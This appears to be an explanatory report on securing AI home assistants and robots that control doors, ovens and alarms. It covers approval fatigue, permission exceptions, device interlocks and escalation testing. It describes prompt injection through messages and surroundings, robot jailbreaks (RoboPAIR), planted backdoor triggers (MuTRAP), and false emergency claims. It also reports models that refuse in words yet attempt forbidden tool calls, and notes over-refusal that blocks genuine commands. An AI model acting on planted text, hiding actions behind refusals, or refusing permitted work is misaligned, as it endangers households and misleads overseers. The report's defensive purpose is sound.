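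Software can also go wrong by treating an old approval as permission for a new action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reviews a coding agent's commands in the user's place. It let through 17% (about nine) of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. The sample is small, but software controlling a door could make the same mistake by treating an owner's approval to let a guest in at six as permission to open the door again at midnight.

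### How often people approve

An approval can meet all these conditions and still be careless. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts, compared with the company's earlier figure of 93%. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a high rate does not prove carelessness. Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests they read those more closely, although people also reject plans because they prefer another approach.

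Anthropic also measured attention more directly. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these figures to support making the classifier the default, and the testers had none of their own files at stake. An owner would probably take more care with her own front door. The stakes stayed the same throughout each session, so they don't explain the decline within it. But testers who clicked through quickly may have reached their fiftieth prompt sooner, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline.

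In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who did not work in software supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Eleven served the day's tasks and seven went beyond them. One group decided on every action. For another, a model approved eight actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven unrequested ones. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. The table shows how often people approved some of the unrequested actions when the software asked.

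| Unrequested action | Decided everything | Model reviewed first | Set their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport about the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| All seven actions | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The airport call is a debatable example of overreach, since many travellers would welcome it. Without it, the overall rates fall to about 32%, 40% and 61%, but the pattern remains. The public post matters most to a household because burglars can learn from it that the house may be empty.

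People who set their own rules did less well than might be expected. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions until the agent was about to act, and then they usually said yes. They approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group.

The last column exaggerates the difference somewhat, because people who had chosen "never" weren't asked and so weren't counted. But the group with rules also blocked only 39.6% of unrequested actions overall, compared with 59.6% for those who decided everything. Yan assigned some late recruits only to the group with rules, and nobody in the study risked real money. It's unclear why setting rules made people more lenient. They may have assumed that their rules had already filtered out anything objectionable.

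The prompts in that study described each action accurately, so a clear description is not enough. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) interviewed and surveyed software practitioners, who cared whether an action matched what they had wanted and whether they could undo it, as well as whether the system permitted it. Their answers suggest that a prompt should also compare the action with the original request. The owner's phone could show that she asked only to hear her messages and that the unlocking follows a text from an unknown number.

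### How one click becomes a permanent exception

An owner who tires of these questions will want to stop them. SEAgent's rule against outside text normally blocks unlocking a door, but a household could change the rule so that the software asks the user instead. In Ji and colleagues' design, the software shows the path the information took and a short description of the risk. The user can then disallow the action (the default), allow it once, or choose "Always allow this pattern".

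Suppose the owner is in a meeting when her sister messages that she has arrived. The owner asks the assistant to read the message and let her sister in. SEAgent asks for approval, and the owner chooses the last option to avoid another interruption. The software then writes a new rule:

allow message tool → assistant → front-door tool.

SEAgent gives this rule priority over the older ones and acts on the first rule that matches, so it never reaches the older rule that would have made it ask the user. If the outside sender persuades the assistant by message to unlock the door next week, the same rule will apply and the door will open without anyone asking the user.

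Ji and colleagues call such an exception highly specific, and it names particular tools, so it wouldn't extend to the oven. But they don't describe an expiry date or any condition on who wrote the message. The rule therefore covers everyone who can send a message, even though the owner was thinking about her sister when she clicked.

Many users of coding agents make similar choices. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had used a mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 reports of damage, and automatic approval contributed to 80 of them.

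Withdrawing permission can be harder than granting it. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and found only six that clearly let users change or revoke a permission, two of them only between sessions. They also found no way to withdraw access to a folder during a session in Claude Cowork, a desktop agent. New sessions started without that access, but an old session still had it when reopened.

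An expiry date limits how many exceptions accumulate. If the owner creates r exceptions a month and each lasts L months, the number in force settles at

N = rL.

If she added two exceptions a month and none expired, she would have 48 after two years. If each lasted three months, she would never have more than about six, few enough to read through. A periodic review could list who created each exception, when the assistant last used it and which devices it now covers. The software could delete unused exceptions and ask separately about each of the others, since a single button to keep them all would make another careless click more likely.

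An expiry date would not have stopped the outside sender's message, because it arrived after only a week. The software shouldn't offer a permanent exception for lock requests that outside text has influenced. Exceptions that expire suit the thermostat better, because a wrong setting usually does damage slowly enough for someone to notice.

### Twenty questions a day or two a week

In Yan's study, the people who decided on every action spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. At that pace, an owner whose assistant asks for approval 20 times a day would spend about 16 hours a year answering 7,300 questions. If the assistant asked twice a week instead, the owner could spend a whole minute on each of the 104 questions and still use less than two hours a year.

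Asking about fewer devices can also make the owner's answers more informative. Suppose ten requests a year are harmful, and all of them involve the door, the oven or the smoke alarm. If the assistant asks about everything, one question in 730 concerns a harmful request. If it asks only about those three devices, about one in ten does, so she has more reason to read each question.

Let d be the share of harmful requests that she refuses, and f the share of harmless ones. Her "yes" multiplies the odds that a request is harmful by

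(1 − d) / (1 − f).

If she approves everything without reading, d and f are both zero and the ratio is 1, so her answer gives the software no information. The table assumes she refuses 3% of harmless requests. Its first row uses the refusal rate of Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts, and the second assumes a much more attentive owner.

| Harmful requests she refuses | Effect of a "yes" on the odds of harm | Harmful requests approved, out of ten |
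|---|---|---|
| 5% | × 0.98 | 9.5 |
| 80% | × 0.21 | 2 |

Nobody has measured whether cutting the questions from 20 a day to two a week would improve attention this much. In Yan's study, people who set their own rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18 but still approved more of the unrequested actions, which is a reason not to assume it would. However, their prompts still mixed necessary actions with unnecessary ones. The case for asking less often depends specifically on leaving out the harmless requests.

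In the example house, the assistant would never ask the owner about a lamp or a thermostat setting within the permitted range. It would ask when the guest wants to operate the oven or the door, and when outside text has influenced a call to either. The software also needs to limit repeated requests, because otherwise a guest could ask for the door forty times, sending the owner forty questions, and would need only one careless yes.

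### Checking who answered

A question sent to the owner is useful only if the software can establish that she answered it. Four common methods provide different evidence.

| Method | Evidence it provides | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Voice recognition | The voice resembles an enrolled person's | It confuses relatives or accepts a recording |
| Spoken PIN | The speaker knows the code | Anyone in the room can overhear it and use it later |
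| Approval on a phone | Someone has access to the owner's phone | A guest has the unlocked phone, or the owner taps without reading |
| Presence at the device | Someone, or a key fob, is at the door | The person there may not be entitled to approve |

Voice recognition takes the least effort, but an error at the front door is serious. It is better suited to choosing which thermostat range applies to a speaker. Even a perfect match identifies only the speaker, so the software still has to establish what that person agreed to.

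A PIN prompt can also fail to tell the user what they are approving. In Google's example of unlocking a door, the assistant asks for the security code without repeating which door it will unlock or for how long. Google's other kind of challenge can repeat the setting, such as by asking whether the user wants the air conditioner to heat to 28 degrees, but it accepts a plain "yes" from anyone. A valid approval needs both an identity check and a description of the action.

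In Google's design, the assistant passes the PIN to the device maker's service, which checks it and can refuse further attempts after too many failures. The model therefore can't open the door by claiming that the PIN was correct. But if the same model transcribes or reads the PIN, the PIN enters its context, where a later attack might extract it. Having the user enter the PIN on a keypad or a separate screen keeps it out of the context.

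Phone approval works best for a guest's request because the owner can answer from work and read the exact action before approving it. The phone should require her fingerprint or passcode for each approval, since a guest may have picked it up unlocked.

Requiring the user to be present stops an outside sender from giving permission, because the sender can't press a button on the door. Google gives the example of a door that requires a challenge only when no key fob is nearby. This is convenient, but it treats being near the door as agreeing to open it. If the owner is standing in the hall with the fob in her pocket, planted text could unlock the door without her being asked. Requiring her to press the fob would prevent that, provided she knew what the press would do.

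### What assistants require before unlocking a door

Google certifies a device maker's integration only if it requires a PIN to unlock, to open doors, garages, gates and windows, to switch cameras on or off, and to disarm alarms. Google says the Gemini mobile app can't complete security actions that need a PIN, so a request to unlock a door sends the user to the separate Google Home app. Google also warns people not to rely on Gemini's home controls where a failure could injure someone.

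The lock maker Nuki says Google Home currently doesn't support locking or unlocking by voice because of the switch to Gemini and the PIN requirement. The restriction is safer, but some users have worked around it. In *Gemini can't control devices that require a PIN*, a 2025 thread on Google's community forum, a representative suggested switching a watch back to the older Google Assistant, which still supported such actions. One customer replied that they had switched both their watch and their phone.

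The move to the Google Home app replaces a spoken code with control of a phone, which isn't always a stronger check. Google lists "One-tap unlock" among the app's settings for locks that use Matter, a common standard for home devices. An owner who turns on this setting should assume that anyone holding her unlocked phone can open the door.

The evidence that Alexa requires a PIN to unlock a door is only a user's report. In *Lock Production Capabilities*, a thread on the SmartThings forum, someone developing a lock writes that Alexa and Google Home both asked for a PIN before unlocking it, while SmartThings did not. Another participant explains that the PIN stops a person outside from unlocking the door by shouting a command through it.

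Home Assistant lets owners decide whether its voice assistant can control the lock. According to Home Assistant's guide for connecting outside apps, Claude asks before using any tool that the user hasn't chosen to always allow. But Claude sometimes doesn't ask, as Michael and Roesner found with the email draft, so an owner can't count on being asked before it uses a lock. Anthropic also announced in October 2026 that an automated check would replace such questions by default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. When Claude does ask, whoever is using the app can answer, so a guest who has borrowed the owner's tablet can approve unlocking the door.

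## What should the device itself refuse, whatever the assistant asks?

When a guest uses the owner's tablet, the model, the policy check and the confirmation all treat the guest as the owner, so the only protection left is in the lock itself. An interlock is a limit that a device or its controller enforces whatever command it receives. Because it doesn't use information about who is asking, nobody can get past it with a false identity or clever wording, but it also restricts the owner as much as anyone else.

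Devices should refuse commands that could do serious harm and that hardly anyone needs to send remotely. Silencing a smoke alarm is the clearest case. Unlocking a door is a harder case, because people often buy connected locks so that they can open the door remotely.

The limit has to be enforced close to the hardware. If it is only a rule in the home's automation software, an attacker who controls an assistant with administrator access to that software can delete it. *PhyAgentOS* (2026), a design for software that runs robots, treats limits near the actuator (the motor or switch that does the physical work) as the most authoritative safety layer, because they still work when the software above them fails.

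### Four limits and the harm they leave

The table gives illustrative limits for four devices in the example house. These limits assume the worst case, in which an attacker fully controls the assistant and can send any command at any time.

| Device | Limit | What it prevents | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Accepts only 12 to 24 °C | Frozen pipes | Waste heat, or keep the house at 12 °C in January |
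| Oven | Switches off after 90 minutes | Heating all day | Heat whatever someone has left inside |
| Front-door lock | Accepts three unlock commands an hour and relocks after two minutes | A door that stays unlocked all night | Let a burglar in |
| Smoke alarm | Ignores remote commands to silence it | A silent alarm during a fire | Tell people over the speakers that it is only a test |

The thermostat's range has to suit everyone in the house, so it is wider than the range the owner allows the teenager. A house loses heat roughly in proportion to the difference between indoor and outdoor temperatures. If it is 4 °C outside, holding the house at 24 °C instead of 19 °C takes

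(24 − 4) / (19 − 4) ≈ 1.33

times as much heat, so the attacker can add about a third to the heating bill. That is annoying but bearable. At the other end of the range, 12 °C protects the pipes but could make a baby or a frail grandparent ill.

The oven's 90-minute limit fails if every command restarts the timer, because ten commands in a row would keep the oven hot for 15 hours. A better design would allow one remote start each time somebody presses a button on the oven. An attacker then couldn't turn on the oven unless somebody had pressed the button, but 90 minutes would still be long enough to set fire to a plastic tray left inside.

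The lock's limits protect least against the worst outcome, a burglary. Three unlockings of two minutes each leave the door unlocked for at most six minutes in an hour, but a burglar needs only a few seconds to get in. The cap must count unlockings over a sliding hour. If it resets on the hour, an attacker can send three commands at 5:59 and three more at 6:00. An attacker can also use up the allowance so that the assistant can't open the door for the owner, who then needs her key. Refusing all remote unlocking between eleven at night and six in the morning would prevent more burglaries, but it would also shut out a teenager who comes home late without a key.

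The alarm's limit is stricter than the owner's rules, which let her silence it briefly through the assistant. She would have to walk over and press its button instead. That seems a small inconvenience for an alarm that an attacker can't silence. An attacker would have only indirect options, such as sending repeated test commands, if the alarm accepts them remotely, which might annoy someone into removing the battery.

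### Who can change a limit

A limit is little use if the assistant can raise it. The Matter standard gives each device its own list of who may do what, with these main levels of access:

| Level | What it adds to the level before |
|---|---|
| View | Read the device's state |
| Operate | Perform the device's main function |
| Manage | Change the device's lasting configuration |
| Administer | Read and change the access list |

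matter.js' *Proxy View Value*, part of the documentation for an open-source version of Matter, attributes its definitions of the last three to section 9.10.4.2 of version 1.3 of the core specification. *ACL Cluster*, a data file for Matter software, defines Manage and Administer in the same words.

An assistant should hold only the Operate privilege, which is enough to switch a lamp or set a temperature. If it held Administer, an attacker who controlled it for a minute could add another controller to a door lock's access list. That controller would still have access to the lock after the owner removed the assistant.

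Operate is still a broad permission. It presumably covers both locking and unlocking, as the SmartThings lock capability did, because unlocking is part of a lock's main function. The Matter SDK's *Access Control Guide* explains that Operate is also enough, by default, to write a device's settings, although particular functions can require a higher level. An assistant with Operate can therefore change the thermostat's range unless the thermostat requires Manage for that change or the manufacturer has fixed the range permanently.

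Matter's access lists name controllers on the home network, not the people who speak to them, so the owner can only choose whether to put the assistant on the lock's list. The assistant may also have more access than its own entry grants. A hub that gives other controllers access to devices needs the Administer privilege, and if the assistant sends commands through the hub, the lock applies the hub's privileges to them. The hub must then restrict the assistant to the commands that the Operate privilege would allow.

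### One credential and 7,000 vacuums

Many devices take their commands from the manufacturer's servers, and a mistake there can expose every customer's home at once. Tech Times' *Programmer Accidentally Hacks 7,000 DJI Robot Vacuums Using a PlayStation Controller* reports that Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his DJI Romo vacuum with a games controller, and used an AI coding assistant, Claude Code, to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers. When he connected, the servers accepted his security token for about 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries.

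He could see serial numbers, battery levels and maps of strangers' homes, and in some cases live camera and microphone feeds. Tech Times doesn't report that he moved anyone else's vacuum. DJI confirmed a permission fault on its servers. Its first patches were partial, and it fully closed the hole after journalists showed that access was still possible. The article is brief and second-hand, so the technical details are less certain than the general nature of the fault.

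Azdoufal's token was genuine. The service evidently established that he was a customer but didn't check which vacuum was his. For a user u and a device d, the missing check is

allow a request only if d ∈ D(u),

where D(u) is the set of devices that u owns or has permission to use. The service has to make this check for every command and every stream of data, using its own records. It can't leave the check to an app or an assistant, because anyone can write a program that omits it, as Azdoufal did without meaning any harm.

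The incident did not involve prompt injection, and a perfectly trained assistant would not have protected the other owners. But the same fault would make prompt injection far more dangerous, because one compromised assistant could reach thousands of homes instead of one. Interlocks in the vacuums would have limited the exposure. For example, a camera shutter that opens only by hand would have blocked the camera's view, though it would not have protected the floor plans.

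### When the harm depends on who is nearby

Fixed limits work for a thermostat because 24 °C has much the same effect on any day, but the same robot movement can be harmless in an empty hallway and dangerous when a toddler is sitting there.

A speed limit helps a little wherever people are. The energy of a moving robot is

E = ½mv²,

where m is its mass and v its speed. A 40-kilogram robot has 20 joules at one metre per second and 1.25 at a quarter of that speed. The motor controller could impose the lower speed whenever a sensor detects someone within a metre. But a slow robot can still tip over a pan of boiling water or stop in front of the only exit.

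As Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) recount in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, the 2024 attack RoboPAIR automatically generated jailbreaking prompts that made even commercial robots behave dangerously. They then present a defence, RoboGuard, that writes new limits as the robot's surroundings change. A designer first gives it general rules, such as not harming anyone. A language model applies each rule to a map of the places, objects and people that the robot has detected, and never receives the user's words, so a user can't talk it out of a rule. Each result is a statement φ⁽ⁱ⁾ in temporal logic, a formal language for what must always or never happen. RoboGuard combines them:

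φ_safe = φ⁽¹⁾ ∧ φ⁽²⁾ ∧ … ∧ φ⁽ⁿ⁾.

Suppose the robot must carry hot soup from the kitchen to the dining room while a toddler is in the hallway. The rule against harming people might become "never go to the hallway". Ordinary code translates the planned route into the same formal language and checks it step by step. If the whole plan satisfies the safety specification, φ_safe, the robot may proceed. If the plan goes through the hallway, RoboGuard replaces it with the safety specification.

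RoboGuard's checking step provably never lets through a plan that violates φ_safe. The proof doesn't cover the first step, in which a model writes the rules and might get them wrong. In some tests, RoboGuard had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon.

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard on a robot planner that used GPT-4o. They chose seven harmful behaviours, including hitting a person and blocking an emergency exit, and wrote ten versions of each. They ran each version in three kinds of simulated environment, for 210 trials per attack. The table shows the attack success rates. The last four attacks adapted to RoboGuard, so the table has no success rates for them without it.

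| Attack | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Fixed jailbreak template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared in advance | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, adapting to RoboGuard's responses | – | 2.5% |
| The same, with access to the robot's map | – | 2.9% |
| The same, with access to the safety rules | – | 3.8% |
| The same, with access to both | – | 5.2% |

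The robot still completed all the safe tasks. The paper's headline figure of "below 3%" excludes the two strongest attackers, but even 5.2% is a large improvement. On a real wheeled robot, RoboPAIR succeeded in all 35 harmful cases without RoboGuard and in none with it. With only 35 cases, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 8%.

One of the real trials shows why the limits have to change during a task. The researchers told the robot to find a person and run into them. Its map contained nobody at first, so RoboGuard let it explore. Once the robot detected someone, RoboGuard wrote a new rule that prevented the collision.

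This depends on an accurate map, as the researchers acknowledge. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) reports that text in a robot's surroundings can take over its decisions without anyone hacking its software. Dorzhiev's *RIPA* (2026) studies prompt injection through a robot's sensors more generally. If false sensor data removed the toddler from the map, RoboGuard would have no basis for closing the hallway. A proximity sensor wired to the motors would still slow the robot down.

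According to *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), a safeguard that inspects each small movement has the most detailed information about the situation, but it must run as fast as the robot's control loop. If that loop runs 100 times a second, each check must finish within ten milliseconds, which is enough time to enforce a speed limit but not to run a large language model. The model is better suited to checking the plan before the robot moves.

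### Harm hidden in the plan

Some harmful plans contain no dangerous movement. In *PROTEA* (2026), Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues at Binghamton University give the example of a robot that pours bleach into a cup, puts the cup on a table and later serves coffee in it. Each movement is gentle, and the robot may do other housework between the three steps, much as ten ordinary minutes passed between the teenager's requests that left the house unlocked.

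PROTEA has a language model judge a robot's plan one action at a time. It first removes objects that the plan doesn't involve from the description of the house, then keeps a record of what each action has changed, such as a cup now containing bleach. To test PROTEA, the researchers inserted harmful behaviours into copies of 750 plans for simulated household tasks. They compared it with showing a model the whole plan at once. In the next table, precision is the share of flagged plans that were harmful, and recall is the share of harmful plans that the model flagged.

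| Judging model | Precision, whole plan | Precision, PROTEA | Recall, whole plan | Recall, PROTEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 80.7% | 94.0% | 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 75.4% | 85.5% | 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 68.9% | 95.5% | 94.6% |

For these three models, PROTEA's extra work produced more false alarms and caught hardly any more attacks. When they looked at one step at a time, they treated walking towards a bin as a threat. PROTEA did help the other three models, which had missed more harmful plans when shown the whole plan. One of them, Phi-4, had caught only 50.7%. A household with a capable judging model would apparently do better to show it the whole plan. All six models are old or small by late 2026, though, so current models may give different results.

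The Binghamton group has also shown how a harmful plan could arise without any pressure on the assistant. In *MuTRAP* (2025), Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues plant a backdoor in the small set of extra parameters that adapts a general model to one robot's work, leaving the general model unchanged. The robot plans normally until a request contains one of several secret trigger words, and then it plans something harmful. With one trigger, the attack succeeded every time in a simulated household. *How AI can hijack robots to attack users* (Van Wonderen, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a robot was asked to cut an apple and cut a model hand instead.

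This is a supply-chain attack, since somebody has to tamper with the parameters or their training data before the robot reaches the house. After that, anyone who knows a trigger can use it in a request that the owner's rules allow, such as slicing fruit. *Silent Sabotage* (2026) describes a backdoor that the robot's own internal state sets off, so the request needs no trigger. Checking who is asking won't stop either attack. Checking the resulting plan might, but the harmful plans in PROTEA's tests came from the researchers' edits, not from a planner with a backdoor.

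An attack's success can depend heavily on the task. In *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), the same planted text, used against the same model in a simulated home, succeeded 50% of the time on one task and 90% on another. In one set of five runs, the robot always returned to its real task of putting away a plate, a bowl and a mug, but never finished because it could no longer place the mug. Recovery by the model doesn't undo physical damage. A force interlock might save the mug if breaking it took an unusually hard grip, but not if the robot dropped it.

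*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that counting every failure to refuse as a physical attack overstates the danger, because the robot may be unable to carry out the request. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) addresses a different problem, "safety-compliant mission hijacking", in which a robot obeys every physical limit while working for the wrong person. A robot that slowly carries the owner's car keys to a stranger at the back door would pass every speed and distance check, so the device must also check who set the task.

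### What governments ask of industrial plants

Factories and power stations have long kept safety systems separate from the software that runs the process. In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries applied similar thinking to AI in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published by CISA, the United States' cybersecurity agency. Operational technology means programmable systems that affect the physical world, including building management, fire control and door access systems.

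The agencies write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, partly because the models can invent plausible but false information. They ask operators to set safe operating bounds and to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. If the AI fails, the process should revert to conventional automation or manual control, and staff should have a procedure for bypassing the AI. The agencies also want staff to keep practising manual operation so that they remember how to do it when the AI fails.

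Two of the recommendations address the assistant's use of its owner's authority. Operators should record the AI's actions under an identity separate from those of people and other machines, so that when the assistant unlocks a door, the log doesn't attribute it to the owner. They should also prefer sending data out to the AI over giving it a permanent connection into the plant. In a home, the assistant would receive the oven's temperature but couldn't send the oven commands.

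The guidance is voluntary, is written for operators of critical infrastructure and reports no test of whether its measures work. It describes language models as typically running on business networks, several layers above the machinery. A home assistant that can unlock the front door doesn't have those layers between it and the hardware, so the case for building limits into the lock is stronger.

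### When a limit blocks an emergency

Rigid limits can also cause harm. Suppose a neighbour collapses in the hall at midnight and the owner, who is abroad, tries to let the ambulance crew in, but the lock stays shut because of the night-time rule. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, makes the general point that stricter rules at run time reduce catastrophic risk but may block harmless requests in unusual cases.

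Let a be the number of attacks a year that the limit would stop and H_a the average harm from each. Let e be the number of emergencies a year in which someone needs the blocked action, q the share of those in which nobody can do it by hand, and H_e the harm when nobody can. The limit is worth having if

aH_a > e·q·H_e.

Nobody has measured these quantities for homes, but a designer can reduce q. The limit should apply only to remote commands, so that a handle always opens the door from inside and a key opens it from outside. Commands that make a device safer, such as switching off the oven, shouldn't count towards any cap. Manual controls matter so much for doors because a door has no single safe position. People want it open in a fire and closed against a burglar.

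The device should not let the assistant lift a limit just because someone reports an emergency. A burglar can report one too, and a claim of urgency worked on one of the agents that Shapira and colleagues studied. If a limit needs an exception, a physical event should trigger it, such as a signal sent directly from the smoke alarm to the lock. A burglar could still set off the alarm to open the lock, so the owner has to decide whether she worries more about being trapped or being robbed.

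Attackers can also exploit instructions meant to keep robots safe, which is the subject of *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026). *AuthGuard-R* explains that false but plausible warnings can keep a robot stopped or distracted. Stopping is usually better than a collision, but not if the robot is blocking a doorway during a fire or was bringing someone their medicine. A person nearby should be able to push the robot aside, whatever state its software is in.

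Manual controls help only people who can reach them. Someone who can't get out of bed may depend on the assistant to open the door for a carer, and then q is close to one. That household might reasonably drop the night-time rule and give the carer a key or code, or install a bedside button that operates the lock without going through the model.

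## How can a deployment be tested for escalation?

Testers can connect the assistant to simulated devices, give it requests from different speakers and messages, and record which commands it sends. The test needs legitimate requests as well as attacks, because an assistant that refused everything would pass a test made only of attacks.

### A test for the example house

A test for the example house could vary five things:

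| What varies | Values |
|---|---|
| Speaker | Owner, teenager, overnight guest |
| Source of the text asking for the action | The speaker, a message, a web page, a saved memory, another agent |
| Number of earlier turns | 0, 5 or 20 |
| Kind of earlier turns | Ordinary or hostile |
| Target action | Lamp, thermostat, camera, oven, front door, smoke alarm |

The sources are adapted from the five attack routes that Ji and colleagues derive from their model of an agent system. The outside sender is listed as a source because that person never speaks to the assistant. A conversation with no earlier turns can't be ordinary or hostile, so there are five possible histories, and the full test has 3 × 5 × 5 × 6 = 450 combinations.

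The tester has to write down the correct result for each combination before running it. Most results come straight from the owner's table. When a request needs the owner's approval, the tester can run it twice, once with a simulated owner who agrees and once with one who declines.

Outside text is harder to label, because some of it should influence the assistant. *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes asking what the writer is entitled to decide. A job applicant's résumé may describe their skills, but it may not instruct an agent to hire them. A message from the owner's sister may tell the assistant when she will arrive, and the assistant may adjust the heating accordingly, but the message can't authorise opening the door. The test should include attacks that add an action and attacks that redirect one, such as substituting a stranger's ID for the daughter's.

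In the ordinary conversation histories, the assistant should actually carry out randomly chosen tasks, as in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*. In the hostile histories, the speaker presses the assistant to take the target action. The tester should also repeat these attempts in fresh conversations, to distinguish gradual erosion from the effect of having more tries.

The test should also vary the owner's wording, with requests such as "do what my sister asks" as well as "read me my sister's message". *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks succeeded far more often when the user named no action and told the agent to follow whatever instructions a text contained.

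### Simulated devices and a record of every call

Tests that let an attacker control an oven or a smoke alarm should not use a real one. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez ran their agents in Home Assistant with dummy devices and a few real ones, such as a light, and left out anything critical. *SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) simulates 17 types of device and follows the Matter standard. The same starting state and actions always produce the same result. The simulator can speed up time, so a tester can check immediately whether the assistant has scheduled the door to unlock at six.

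The test must record tool calls because a model can refuse in words and act anyway. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six models with mock tools in areas such as finance and law. Even when the instructions stressed safety, they found 219 cases in which the final message refused but the model had attempted a forbidden call. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs and attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them. Some models may have made the call first and refused afterwards, but a later refusal doesn't reverse a physical action such as opening a door.

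Two other studies found similar gaps in open-weight models. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five models matching requests with and without tools. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests it refused in plain chat led to an unsafe call when tools were available. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) found that 33.6% of the tool calls seven small models made for harmful requests came with a written refusal, although the tool only fetched a web page.

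*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes the same gap in a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which controlled a real robot arm in an experiment by Grover. The model declined all 15 hazardous instructions when asked beforehand whether it would carry them out, but it refused none when given them to act on, and it completed the harm in four trials. A tester who only asked the model about its intentions would have concluded that it was safe.

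For each request, the log should record the call the model proposed, the policy check's decision and the device's final state. Cartagena and Teixeira found that blocking forbidden calls did not detectably reduce how often models attempted them. If a door stays shut, the log therefore has to show whether the model never tried to open it or the policy check blocked the attempt. Otherwise the owner could loosen a rule without realising that only that rule was keeping the door shut.

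### Unsafe executions and completed requests

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PromptShield Home*, measure safety and usefulness separately. For each case i, let z_i be 1 if the device should act and 0 if it should not, and let e_i be 1 if the system executes the action and 0 otherwise. The unsafe-execution rate is the share of cases requiring no action in which the system acts:

UER = (number of cases with z_i = 0 and e_i = 1) / (number with z_i = 0).

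The safe-completion rate is the share of cases requiring action in which it acts:

SCR = (number of cases with z_i = 1 and e_i = 1) / (number with z_i = 1).

A good system has a low UER and a high SCR. A single accuracy score can hide a failure on either, as Zhang and colleagues' own benchmark shows. They filmed staged scenes in a home with a smart speaker, lights, cameras and a television. Each scene came with a possible device action, and the system had to execute it, block it or ask the user. Some scenes included television speech or people talking to each other.

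Of the 17 scored clips, 14 called for no action. Two of the others contained genuine commands, and the third showed a real fall that should have triggered an emergency alert. A system that blocks everything is therefore right 82.4% of the time without completing either genuine command. The table gives the results for some of the systems.

| System | Unsafe executions, out of 14 | Required actions completed, out of 3 | Accuracy |
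|---|---|---|---|
| Always block | 0 | 0 | 82.4% |
| Conventional detectors | 14 | 3 | 17.6% |
| Vision model | 0 | 0 | 76.5% |
| Vision model with speech transcript | 4 | 0 | 58.8% |
| Audio-visual model | 1 | 0 | 5.9% |
| Three specialist agents | 0 | 0 | 82.4% |
| Several models with an arbiter | 1 | 1 | 64.7% |

The three specialist agents and the always-block system tied for the highest accuracy. The audio-visual model had the lowest accuracy because it asked the user about 16 of the 17 clips, and the scoring counted nearly all of those questions as errors.

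All nine model configurations missed the real fall. Some asked the user instead of blocking the alert, which doesn't help if the person is unconscious. Zhang and colleagues recommend using a physical sensor to detect falls and a model to filter out false alarms. The idea is sensible, but they didn't test it. They also recorded what they expected the conventional detectors to do in each scene instead of running them.

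The sample is too small for fine comparisons. One clip changes the UER by 7.1 percentage points and the SCR by 33.3, so the difference between zero and one unsafe execution means very little. A single run of each clip isn't enough either, because the audio-visual model changed its decision on 16 of the 17 clips over five runs. The models were also fairly small and open-weight, so the results don't show how the strongest current models would do.

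Cartagena and Teixeira's results also show the need for a usefulness measure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of attacks under neutral instructions, far more than the other models, but it made no tool calls in 74%. In a home, only the SCR would show whether such a model was careful or just inactive.

### What no successes in 300 trials means

Suppose that each of n independent attacks has the same chance p of opening the door. The chance that none succeeds is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

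p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If 300 trials produce no successes, the upper bound on the true success rate is about 1%. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing no successes would be below 5%.

| Trials with no success | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 15,000 | 0.02% |

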